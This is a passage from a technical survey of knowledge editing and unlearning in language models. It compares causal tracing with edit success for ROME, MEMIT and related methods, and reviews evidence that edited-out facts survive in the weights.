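In practice, the spillover was modest. Across 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one on 96.4% of reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model credited him with the first vaccine but still gave astronomy and astrophysics as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan.

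Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they generalized best to rewordings when made at around layer 18, inside the region that tracing had identified. But this is a match between two averages, so it doesn't show that a fact with an unusual trace needs an edit in an unusual place.

### Spreading a change over several layers

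ROME is designed to edit one fact at a time, and on GPT-J its results began to deteriorate at around 32 edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which can insert thousands of facts at once. MEMIT differs from ROME in two ways.

The first is that MEMIT doesn't insist on an exact result. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes both methods as balancing the preservation of old memories against the storage of new ones. ROME makes the new memory a strict condition, while MEMIT adds the errors on new facts to the errors on old ones and minimizes the sum:

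Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = M₁ − WK₁

Here Δ is the change to W. K₁ and M₁ hold the new keys and their intended values, and C₀ is C multiplied by an adjustable weight. In the example above, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would move the Space Needle's output only halfway, from (0, 2) to (1, 1), which is a tie between the two cities. A smaller weight on the old facts would move it further.

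The second difference is that MEMIT edits a range of layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, where tracing gave the MLPs the largest role. MEMIT first searches for a vector z that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 8. It then works upward from layer 3 and changes each MLP so that it supplies part of the remaining gap:

share for layer l = (z − current stream after layer 8) / (8 − l + 1)

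MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J in order, to close the gap between the hidden state at layer 8 and one that would produce the new answer. It assigns a sixth of the gap to layer 3, reruns the model with that layer edited, assigns a fifth of what is left to layer 4, and so on until layer 8 takes all of the remainder. Meng and colleagues spread the change across layers because earlier work suggested that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% when ROME was applied to one fact after another.

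MEMIT's weakness is that it calculates the gap at layer 8 but adds part of the correction at layer 3, and layers 4 to 8 may respond to what layer 3 adds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, examined the resulting error in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They replaced one MLP's output with MEMIT's target for it and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose. The rise was close to 1.0 with the last layer's share of the gap but below 0.1 with the first layer's. When they searched for a separate vector for each layer, the rise was close to 1.0 at every layer.

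Part of that contrast comes from the design of the test. The first layer's share is only a fifth or a sixth of the gap, and MEMIT doesn't rely on that share alone to produce the answer, so a low score doesn't show that the share points in the wrong direction.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the weight change at layer l can be from the ideal one:

‖Δ_ideal − Δ_used‖ ≤ (‖R_l − R_L‖ + (L − l)‖R_L‖) · ‖Q‖

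R_l is the ideal gap for layer l, R_L is the gap at the last edited layer L, and Q is the part of the MEMIT formula that follows R. The upper limit on the error grows with the distance L − l, but, as they acknowledge, the error itself may not. The second term is also looser than it needs to be, because dividing R_L by L − l + 1 changes it by at most its own length, however far layer l is from L. The first term is more informative. In their measurements, the ideal gap differed more from R_L in layers further from the last one.

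Li and colleagues got more convincing evidence when they calculated a fresh vector at each layer in turn instead of spreading one across the layers. In Llama 3, the search for a vector took 25 steps at layer 4, about 11 at layer 5, fewer than one on average at layer 6, and none after that, so two layers were enough. Their remedy, BLUE, edits only the first and last layers of the traced range and gives each its own vector. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, BLUE raised MEMIT's success on the edited prompts from 65.7% to 99.6%, and its success at preserving similar facts from 51.6% to 83.8%. The average improvement across four editing methods, three models and two datasets was 35.59%.

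BLUE changes both the number of layers and the vectors, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the spreading error. The single-layer tests still matter for localization, because any layer in the traced range could produce the new answer, provided the vector was made for that layer.

### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

Meng and colleagues tried MEMIT on five sets of layers in GPT-J. A set of late MLPs with weak tracing effects did considerably worse than the four sets in the traced region, and they concluded that tracing was important to the method's success. This again compares averages, and many individual facts in GPT-J trace to layers outside the range that MEMIT edits. If an edit has to replace the stored fact, editing layer 6 should work better for facts that trace to layer 6 than for other facts.

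Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact with ROME at layer 6 and, separately, at eight other layers from 1 to 28. They measured success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P_after(new answer) − P_before(new answer)) / (1 − P_before(new answer))

A score of 0 means the edit left the new answer's probability unchanged, and 1 means it raised that probability to 1. Raising the probability of "Portland" from 0.02 to 0.99, for instance, scores 0.99. For each fact and layer, they compared this score with the tracing effect, which is the fraction of the lost probability that came back when they restored five MLPs centred on that layer.

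At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces at that layer were slightly harder to edit there. In most layers the correlation was close to zero. Regressions then predicted the rewrite score from the layer alone, the tracing effect alone, and both together. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a regression explains.

| Predictor | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
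| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds 0.1 percentage points. Hase and colleagues found similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset of questions called ZSRE, and with a different localization method that sets activations to zero. They also looked at the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, since these facts would most plausibly have a specific location. For these, adding the tracing effect raised R² from 0.927 to 0.929.

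### Five kinds of edit

Replacing a fact may be the wrong task for this comparison, since tracing restores a true answer and ROME inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, each closer to tracing in some respect. They used ROME, MEMIT, and two kinds of fine-tuning, which changed either one layer or five adjacent layers and capped how much any weight could change. The last column shows the largest improvement in R² from tracing across the four methods.

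| Task | Subject in the prompt | Goal | Largest gain from tracing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error Injection | Intact | Make "Portland" more likely | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Intact | Make the answer that the model gives for a noised subject more likely | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Intact | Make "Seattle" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Intact | Make "Seattle" more likely | 0.011 |
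| Fact Forcing | Noised | Make "Seattle" more likely | 0.032 |

Tracing added almost nothing for Fact Erasure, which is the most surprising result because knowing where a fact is should help most with deleting it.

Fact Forcing was the only task with a clear positive relationship between tracing and edit success, and only when the edit was made by fine-tuning. With five-layer fine-tuning, R² rose from 0.634 for the layer alone to 0.666 with tracing, so tracing explained about 3% more of the variance. Even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

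Noise seems to explain why tracing results were related to editing success in Fact Forcing, the only task in which the edit has to work on the same scrambled name as the trace. The other tasks varied the target answer and whether the edit raised or lowered its probability, but neither change produced such a relationship. This fits Zhang and Nanda's worry that noise puts the model in an abnormal state. Few people need a model to recognize the Space Needle from a scrambled name, so the one success has little practical use.

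### Was there anything to predict?

An R² of 0.016 would mean little if all the edits succeeded, because there would be no variation in success to explain. This is a real concern because ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28.

The appendix to Hase and colleagues' paper lets us check how much the last layer matters. Predictions from the tracing effect had a root mean square error of 0.315 and an R² of 0.016. Since R² is one minus the squared error divided by the variance, the total variance must be about 0.315² / (1 − 0.016) = 0.101. The average scores at all layers but the last lie between 0.96 and 1, so the variance among those averages is at most 0.02² = 0.0004, or 0.4% of the total. Layer choice explains 94.7% of the variance, so more than 94 of those percentage points must come from the difference between layer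 28, the last layer, and the rest. For that difference to be so large, the average score at layer 28 must be close to zero.

Editing layer 28, the last layer, was bound to fail because ROME writes its new vector at the last subject token, and no later attention sublayer can carry it to the end of the prompt. The 0.947 therefore mostly reflects the architecture and is very weak evidence about whether layer 5 or layer 17 is better to edit.

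The ceiling also weakens the evidence against tracing but doesn't remove it. Scores still varied by about 0.07 within layers, and adding the tracing effect reduced the unexplained share of the variance only from 5.3% to 5.2%, which is about 2% of what had been unexplained.

A fairer test uses scores with more variation left to explain. The paraphrase score is the rewrite score on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is 1 if the new answer's probability doesn't change for similar subjects, and lower if it does. For ROME the R² values were:

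| Score | Layer | Tracing effect | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| Paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 |

For paraphrases, the choice of layer leaves 72% of the variance in edit success unexplained, and tracing explains only another 2.4 percentage points. Even this small effect probably counts against editing facts where they are traced, since on the average of the three scores, edits at most layers tended to do slightly worse when the fact had a strong trace there. Neither the layer nor the trace predicted much about side effects on similar subjects.

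I would therefore judge the paper's two conclusions separately. The first, that tracing doesn't predict where to edit a particular fact, holds up on the scores that are not close to their maximum. The conclusion that layer choice matters far more is true of the rewrite score mainly because one of the tested layers had almost no chance of working.

Tracing still gave useful guidance at a coarser level, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. It drew attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

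### Why an edit can work away from the trace

To explain this, Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A strong enough vector from another layer can then override what those layers write. On this view, tracing may correctly identify where a fact is stored, but the fact can be edited in a different layer.

They object that later layers depend on what earlier ones write, so where new information enters the stream should matter. They cite a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that layers can't be swapped freely. Meng and colleagues had cited the same study as evidence that swapping layers changes little, in support of their conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact. The deletion and reordering experiments suggest that both readings are partly right, since models tolerate some disorder in the middle layers but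 very little in the earliest ones.

However, the difficulty may be smaller than it looks, because ROME searches for a new v\* for whichever layer it edits. All the later layers run during the search, so it accounts for their responses. In the toy network, adding (0, 2) at layer 5 failed because layer 8 cancelled it. A search at layer 5 could find (−1, 1) instead, which changes the stream from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The second coordinate then stays at layer 8's threshold, so the unit there does nothing and the model answers "Seattle". The single-layer tests by Li and colleagues are consistent with this, since vectors made for each layer worked at every layer they tried.

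A second explanation is that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact when the model runs with its present weights, while editing shows what the model does after those weights are changed. Hase and colleagues conclude that a successful edit may not be evidence for a claim about location, although many studies, including the one that introduced ROME, have validated their localization results this way. I find that conclusion persuasive. The difference explains why the mismatch between tracing and editing results is not a contradiction, but we still can't predict from it which layers will work for editing.

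Hochman and colleagues offer a more specific account, based on their finding that several layers have to process a subject before the model can answer. They suggest that an edit succeeds by changing one of these necessary steps, whether or not the knowledge is there, but they didn't test this with edits. If they are right, edits should work better at layers on a fact's computation path than at other layers.

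ROME seems to work across too wide a range of layers for this account. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the subject needed no further processing after about layer 5 on average, but ROME scored above 96% in GPT-J even at layer 25. Because these are different models, a direct test would have to edit and trace paths in the same one. But if GPT-J processes subjects similarly, an edit can work well at a layer that the original computation didn't need.

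### One layer for nearly every fact

If editing depended on each fact's own location, choosing a separate layer for each fact should work much better than using one layer for all of them. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) compared the two approaches in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, using R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. They edited every fact at every layer, recorded the best result for each fact, and then found the single layer with the best average result across all facts, which they call a golden layer. The table gives the percentage of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicted correctly, first with the best layer for each fact and then with the single layer.

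| Model | ZSRE | WikiBio | WikiRecent | CounterFact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 / 99.9 | 89.0 / 82.6 | 99.7 / 98.9 | 100.0 / 98.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 96.9 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 99.1 | 99.0 / 97.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 100.0 / 97.6 | 93.0 / 85.4 | 99.9 / 97.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 |

The single layer was never more than 2.5 points behind except on WikiBio, which has much longer texts. The gap there was 6.4 points in GPT-2 XL and 7.6 in Gemma. When a fifth dataset is included, the difference was not statistically significant in 6 of 15 cases (five according to the paper's text, but six in its results).

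Even these gaps probably overstate the value of knowing a fact's own layer. The best-layer figure uses whichever layer turned out to work best for each fact, so it benefits from luck. Suppose an edit at any of 48 layers worked 80% of the time, purely at random. Nearly every fact would have at least one layer where the edit worked, so the best-layer figure would be almost 100%. The best single layer across all facts would score only a little above 80%, so there would be a large gap even though no fact had a layer of its own.

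A golden layer isn't unique either. Datta and colleagues also chose the layer using about a tenth of the data and tested it on the rest. For CounterFact in Gemma, they chose layer 8, which scored 99.4%, but layer 35 did best on the test set, with 100.0%. In GPT-2 XL, the best layers for the five datasets all fell between 15 and 19, close to the region tracing had found.

The best layer to edit also depends on the metric. For ZSRE in Gemma, layer 18 was best for the original prompts and layer 40 for rewordings. In GPT-2 XL, editing the last layer changed other facts least, giving it the best locality score on every dataset. Edits there would score well if they did almost nothing, so a locality score is misleading on its own.

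Some choice of layer is still worthwhile. On ZSRE, Datta and colleagues compared the average of three random layers with a layer that they chose by a gradient method. The method scores each layer by

score(l) = Σ g_old(l) · g_new(l)

where the sum runs over a sample of facts and g_old(l) and g_new(l) are the gradients of the model's error on the old and new answers with respect to layer l's weights. The chosen layer scored 98.5% against 85.4% for random layers in GPT-2 XL, and 95.4% against 82.0% in Gemma. In LLaMA2 the difference was only 96.3% against 95.8%, though it grew to 89.9% against 81.2% on rewordings. With only three random layers, a single bad one can account for much of a gap.

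Tracing did less well at finding a good layer for a whole dataset. On WikiBio in GPT-2 XL, the layer it selected scored 68.9%, compared with 74.8% for the gradient method and 82.6% for the golden layer. Datta and colleagues report that tracing still beats random choice, so it has some value as a rough guide to which layer to edit in a given model, though not for an individual fact.

An edit probably doesn't have to be made where the fact is stored. If the golden-layer result instead meant that all facts are stored in the same place, it would be hard to explain why traces peak in different places for different facts, or why layers 8 and 35 of the same model give almost equal results. A fact may still have a location, but finding a layer where the edit works won't reveal it. In practice, an engineer can choose a layer by trying edits on a small sample, as long as the trial includes rewordings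 and neighbouring facts. If the same layer works for facts that the model stores elsewhere, though, the edit may leave the original weights for those facts unchanged.

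## What remains of the old fact after an edit

Deleting a whole layer often leaves a model's answer unchanged, because other layers supply the same information or make up for the loss. Yet ROME can replace the answer by changing a single matrix in one layer, which is puzzling if the model can recall the fact along several routes. Researchers have looked for an explanation in edited models, and much of what they found suggests that the other routes still work.

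### Outweighing the old answer

Editing an MLP can change a model's answer even when deleting that MLP does not, partly because deletion only removes what the MLP contributed to the residual sum, while an edit can make it add a vector of almost any size. Suppose three MLPs each add 1.0 to the score of "Seattle". Deleting one leaves 2.0, and the model still answers "Seattle". If an edit instead makes that MLP add 6.0 to the score of "Portland", the model answers "Portland", although the other two MLPs still add 1.0 each to "Seattle".

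Even the edited matrix keeps nearly all of its old content. In GPT-2 XL, its input has 6,400 dimensions, and ROME's rank-one update changes its response along only one direction in that space. ROME does overwrite the matrix's output for the Space Needle's key.

### One mask for thousands of edits

Even if most of the old content survives an edit, the model may no longer be able to use it to produce the old answer. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All* by deleting some of the edited weights and checking whether the old answer came back. They also asked whether the same deletions would work for many different edits.

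Their mask K has one entry, 0 or 1, for each weight in the edited matrix Ŵ. Multiplying Ŵ by K entry by entry keeps the weights marked 1 and sets the others to zero, including the part of each weight that was there before the edit. For ROME, they trained one mask on 3,000 separate edits to CounterFact facts, swapping in each edit's matrix in turn and updating only the mask.

The training loss has three terms. The first is the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and those of the unedited model, which discourages general damage. The second penalizes the mask unless the old answer is at least 20 times as probable as the new one. The third penalizes the mask if it deletes more than 10% of the weights.

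They then tested the mask on 1,700 held-out edits covering the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask on the last edited layer, and tested it on a model with 1,000 other edits. An edit counts as reversed if the old answer becomes more probable than the new one. The last column shows how often the masked model's top prediction matched the unedited model's.

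| Method and model | Weights deleted | Reversed, training edits | Reversed, unseen edits | Same top prediction, unseen edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

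Without a mask, at most 7.2% of the edited models' answers passed the test for reversal. The 82% for GPT-2 XL is about the most one could expect, because in Meng and colleagues' tests the unedited model preferred the true answer for only about 78% of CounterFact facts.

The mask also repaired some side effects. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask brought it down to 25.7.

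### Could the mask have supplied the answers?

A mask for GPT-2 XL has about 10 million entries, which is plenty to fit 3,000 facts, so in principle it could create the old answers instead of uncovering them. The main control for this is to test the mask on edits it wasn't trained on. For example, a mask trained without any examples about the actress Danielle Darrieux can't have memorized that her native language is French.

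The mask could still have learned that "French" is a likely answer to questions about native languages, since the training and test facts share their relations. Holmov and colleagues tested the masks on ten new relations, where they reversed 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2. The drop from 79% to 59% in LLaMA suggests that some of that mask's success depended on the relations it was trained on.

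They also compared the mask with simpler ways of choosing weights. Deleting the weights that the edit had changed most reversed over 90% of edits, but only after removing 30% of the matrix. Deleting whole columns required removing 90% or more. Arbitrary damage therefore doesn't seem to be enough to reverse an edit, although they didn't report results for a random mask of the same size, which would be the most direct check.

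Better evidence comes from a method with almost nothing to fit. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size:

Ŵ = Σ_i σ_i · u_i · v_iᵀ, with σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …

An edit that strongly promotes one answer should be among the largest pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece and the ROME update had a cosine similarity of 0.98. Youssef and colleagues dropped the largest k pieces, without training or knowing which fact the edit had changed. They tried k up to 15 on 310 edits and counted how often the next token matched the unedited model's.

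| Model | k = 1 | Best k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% |

Choosing the best k afterwards inflates these numbers slightly, but a choice among 15 values holds too little information to supply hundreds of answers. The recovery wasn't always exact. One edit had changed a singer's citizenship to Belgian. Llama 3 answered "Canada" before the edit and "the United States" after the reversal.

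The old answer therefore survives most of these edits in a form that the model can still use. The claim that all edits rely on the same small set of weights has weaker support. In GPT-2 XL, the edits changed the weights that the mask deletes only a tenth as much as they changed the average weight, so the mask can hardly be undoing the edit one weight at a time. It may instead disturb the model in a way that happens to counteract edits of this kind.

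In another experiment, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the masked weights are necessary for editing, which seems too strong because more than a third of the edits still worked. A mask trained to favour true answers would probably also interfere with false ones, whether or not edits normally depend on those weights.

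### What later layers do with the new vector

Holmov and colleagues propose that the edited MLP writes an amplified signal, which later attention layers attend to so strongly that the old fact doesn't reach the output. ROME edits do produce very strong signals in GPT-2 XL. The MLP contributed 4.55 to the new answer's logit after editing, compared with 0.13 to the old answer's logit before. The old answer had an average probability of 0.045 before the edit, and the new answer had 0.87 after it.

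They used the logit lens to split the answer's score into contributions from attention and MLPs. After an edit, the attention contributions rose sharply in later layers, while those of the later MLPs stayed roughly the same. The mask removed most of the rise in attention. In LLaMA-3.2, the rise came mainly in layers 19–21. But the probabilities there were oddly small, and the new answer averaged only 0.0002, so the measurement may have missed the form of the answer the model actually gives.

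"Over-attention" is an inference from these contributions. A head's output is its attention weight times the vector it reads, so an increase in either can make the output grow. If a head gives "Needle" a weight of 0.3 and the vector there would add 1.0 to "Portland" at full weight, the head adds 0.3. If an edit raises that 1.0 to 10.0, the head adds 3.0 with the same attention weight. In practice, normalization limits this growth. Holmov and colleagues cite other work that found excessive attention to edited subjects, but their decomposition can't separate the two causes.

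Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compared about 50 successful and 50 failed edits for each of four methods in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. They measured how much each sublayer's output c raises the log-probability of an answer y when added to the stream h:

contribution = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

They then subtracted the same sublayer's contribution before the edit. Promotion of the new answer came mostly from attention in the middle and later layers. MLPs did little to promote it in GPT-2 XL and somewhat more in LLaMA2-7B. Attention and MLPs in the middle layers both helped suppress the old answer.

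One of the four methods changes no weights and instead puts the new fact and some examples in the prompt. It produced a broadly similar pattern, so the rise in attention is less likely to be peculiar to ROME and MEMIT. In Geva and colleagues' account of normal recall, attention in later layers extracts the answer from the subject's token, so an edit may simply strengthen the vector that this step reads.

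These contributions are direct effects, and a large one doesn't prove that a sublayer is a good place to intervene. Cao and colleagues tested that with MEGA, a method that shifts activations at the last token without changing the weights. Shifting the stream after attention in layers 15–40 of GPT-2 XL gave the new answer in 99% of 120 cases, compared with 3% for shifting MLP outputs in the same layers. ROME succeeds by changing an MLP, but it acts at the subject's token, before attention has moved anything to the end of the prompt.

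### Prompts that bring the old answer back

If the old fact is still available, the right prompt might revive it without any change to the weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain question but returns to the old one in certain contexts. Before the question, they put an encyclopedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question asking whether the old fact is true.

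In Llama 3 8B, ROME edits succeeded on every plain question, but the old answer returned in 55%, 62% and 38% of cases with the three contexts. For AlphaEdit, a newer method related to MEMIT and designed to protect other knowledge, the rates were 73%, 68% and 35%. Xie and colleagues kept only test cases in which at least one of three editing methods failed in this way, so these are not failure rates for typical edits.

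Patching activations from the misleading prompt into a run on the plain one traced the reversals to two places. At the last token of the subject, in early layers, the context weakened the build-up of the new answer but hardly strengthened the old one. At the last token of the prompt, in later layers, particular attention heads wrote the old answer into the residual stream. Switching off the most prominent of these heads after ROME edits lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new one's from 16% to 21%. The old answer was still more likely, so other components must contribute too.

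All three contexts name or describe the old answer, so the later heads could be copying "Seattle" from the prompt, much as the name movers copy "Mary", without recalling anything about the Space Needle. Putting a third city in the context would help separate copying from recall.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* with a test that never mentions the old answer. They edited Qwen2.5 7B with MEMIT, then asked it whether the edited statement was true. The model produced the new answer to the plain prompt for 93.4% of the CounterFact edits, but judged the statement correctly in only 37.3% of cases. It may have been using the old fact, though a general tendency to answer "false" would produce the same result.

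Liu and colleagues also found that edited models are often insensitive to negation. After an edit changed Danielle Darrieux's native language to English, a model would also complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Across MEMIT's CounterFact edits to Llama 3, the new answer followed 98.2% of plain prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. The edit acts at "Darrieux", before the model reaches "not", so it writes the same vector in both prompts, and only later computation can take the negation into account. On another dataset the new answer followed just 6.2% of negated prompts, which suggests that later computation sometimes does take the negation into account.

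### Why edits don't carry over to related facts

Someone who learns that the Space Needle is in Portland can work out that it is in Oregon. Editing researchers call this portability. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it as correct downstream reasoning from an edit, including other names for the subject and reversed relations, and notes that many studies leave it out.

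Cao and colleagues measured it on 120 edits from RippleEdits, a benchmark for the consequences of an edit. The table shows ROME's accuracy, with an example edit that gives the musician Prince a different sibling.

| What the question asks for | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prince's sibling | 96% | 99% |
| The same, with Prince's full name | 53% | 73% |
| The profession of Prince's sibling | 22% | 20% |
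| The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) | 0% | 4% |

The last kind of question is the hardest for other methods too. In tests on 100 edits, *SUIT* (2025) reports a score of zero for MEMIT, AlphaEdit and its own method. Some of these failures would happen without any edit, because models often fail to combine two facts they know.

Holmov and colleagues attribute poor portability to suppression, which leaves the old fact available for answering related questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, give a more specific reason, based on where GPT-J recalls a fact. To name the capital of the country of which Pablo Picasso is a citizen, the model must first identify Spain, which the prompt never mentions. They used the logit lens and found that the intermediate answer peaked at the last token around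 layers 15–17 and the final answer around layers 21–24. Weakening the intermediate answer in the outputs of MLPs 17–21 made those MLPs promote the final answer less.

An edit to early MLPs at the token "Spain" can't affect this computation, because the prompt doesn't contain that token and the model represents Spain in the residual stream only after the early layers have run. After an edit with PMET, a variant of MEMIT, GPT-J answered 64.3% of two-step questions correctly when the edited fact was the first step and 2.9% when it was the second. On a larger set of questions where the edited fact came late in the chain, GPT-J gave the old answer 44.3% of the time before editing and 41.9% after.

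That last pair of numbers may be the clearest sign that the old fact survives, because it was obtained without a trained mask or a prompt that hints at the old answer. It also suggests that deeper layers have their own access to the fact. When Zhang and colleagues made a second edit in deeper MLPs, using two-step prompts, accuracy on the late-chain questions rose from 6.5% to 33.4%. In a separate comparison, editing the early layers with the same prompts brought no improvement. The choice of layer therefore matters for late-chain questions, even though many layers work about equally well for a direct question.

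An edit that takes effect only when the subject's name appears would carry over poorly even if it had completely erased the old fact from the edited layer. Low portability is therefore weak evidence that an edit suppressed the old fact rather than erased it. Changing weights doesn't always lead to low portability, either. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports high portability across 1,000 successive edits, where AlphaEdit stayed at around 0.4. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) improved multi-step scores by 9.4% over the best earlier method, but it did this by also editing the other changed facts in each chain, so the model had less to infer. For someone who only needs up-to-date answers, leaving the weights alone may be the better choice. Ren and colleagues found that a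 simple system that looks up new facts in an external store outperformed every weight-editing method they tested.

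## Unlearning at locations found by analysis

Unlearning has to remove a fact from the weights, whereas an edit can succeed even if the old fact stays there. Many unlearning methods still use the locating step of locate-then-edit. They score a model's components or weights by how much they matter for the forget set, then train only a selected subset to forget. If that subset holds the knowledge, this should remove it with little damage to anything else.

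### Training a model to forget

The training objective usually has two parts:

minimize forget loss + λ · retain loss

The retain loss is normally the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and λ sets its weight. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent makes the model's predictions on the forget set worse. Adding the retain loss gives gradient difference, one of the standard methods in *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark in which models have to forget fictional authors.

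Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. The loss keeps growing as the probability of the old answer approaches zero, so training can go on damaging the model long after it has stopped giving that answer. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a fix that treats each item in the forget set as an example of a bad answer. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) writes the loss for one answer as

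NPO loss = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), with r = P_now(answer) / P_original(answer)

Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and the two methods take the same step. With β = 0.9, the factor is only about 0.03 once the answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, so the updates become very small. As β approaches 0, the factor approaches 1 throughout training and the method becomes gradient ascent.

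### Scoring weights by their gradients

Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, want a model to forget where J.K. Rowling lives but still name her best-known book. Their method, MemFlex, pairs each question that the model should forget with a random answer and computes the gradient of the loss. It does this five times and averages the results into a gradient G_f for each module of the network. A similar procedure on the facts to keep gives G_r. MemFlex then trains only the modules for which

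cos(G_f, G_r) < μ and ‖G_f‖ > σ

where μ and σ are thresholds. A large G_f means that a small change to the module would strongly affect the unwanted fact. A high cosine means that the change that makes the model wrong about Rowling's address would also make it wrong about her books, so MemFlex leaves that module alone. On two 7-billion-parameter chat models, it improved the average success score by 7.97% over existing methods. Most of the benefit was in what the model retained, and on private information it forgot only modestly well.

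WAGLE, the method that Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, introduced, scores individual weights. It estimates how the forget loss would change if weight i changed slightly and the model then readjusted to keep the retain loss low. Assuming that the retain loss has the same curvature γ in every direction, the score is

S_i = θ_i · g_f,i − (1/γ) · g_r,i · g_f,i

Here θ_i is the weight's value, and g_f,i and g_r,i are the gradients of the forget and retain losses. The first term measures how much the forget loss depends on the weight, and the second corrects for the readjustment. WAGLE trains the weights with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, and freezes the rest.

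Jia and colleagues set γ to 0.000001 for TOFU and for WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, but to 10,000 for the Harry Potter books. The small value multiplies the second term by a million, so unless the retain gradients are tiny, the highest scores go to weights that both the forget set and the retain set depend on. The large value nearly removes the second term, leaving an existing score for pruning networks. WAGLE may therefore be selecting different kinds of weights for different tasks.

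WAGLE worked better than training every weight. Before unlearning, the model scored 58.2% on a general knowledge test. After gradient difference on WMDP, it scored 55.3% with WAGLE and 44.6% when every weight was trained, and it also forgot slightly more with WAGLE. The next section covers a harder test, comparison with randomly chosen weights.

Both scores depend on gradients, which show where a small change would have a large effect. The selected weights may therefore be effective places to intervene, but the scores don't show that those weights store the knowledge.

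Causal tracing is another way to choose where to unlearn. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) applied it to models that answer questions about people from text or from images, and found that the two kinds of question relied on largely separate bands of MLPs. The researchers unlearned people's identities for text questions first and then for image questions. In LLaVA-1.5, training the whole decoder in both phases cut the score from 36 to 18 on text questions that the model should still answer, while the localized method cut it only to 34. The localized method also made the model forget more of the image questions it was meant to forget, but more of those it was meant to keep as well. The methods differed in more than their choice of layers, so location may not explain the whole improvement.

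### Removing the lookup or the extraction

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case so far for choosing a location carefully. It compares two kinds of localization. Output tracing ranks components by their effect on the final answer, and includes causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster gradient-based approximation. Fact-lookup localization looks for the MLPs that add a fact to the subject's vector, a stage Geva and colleagues call subject enrichment.

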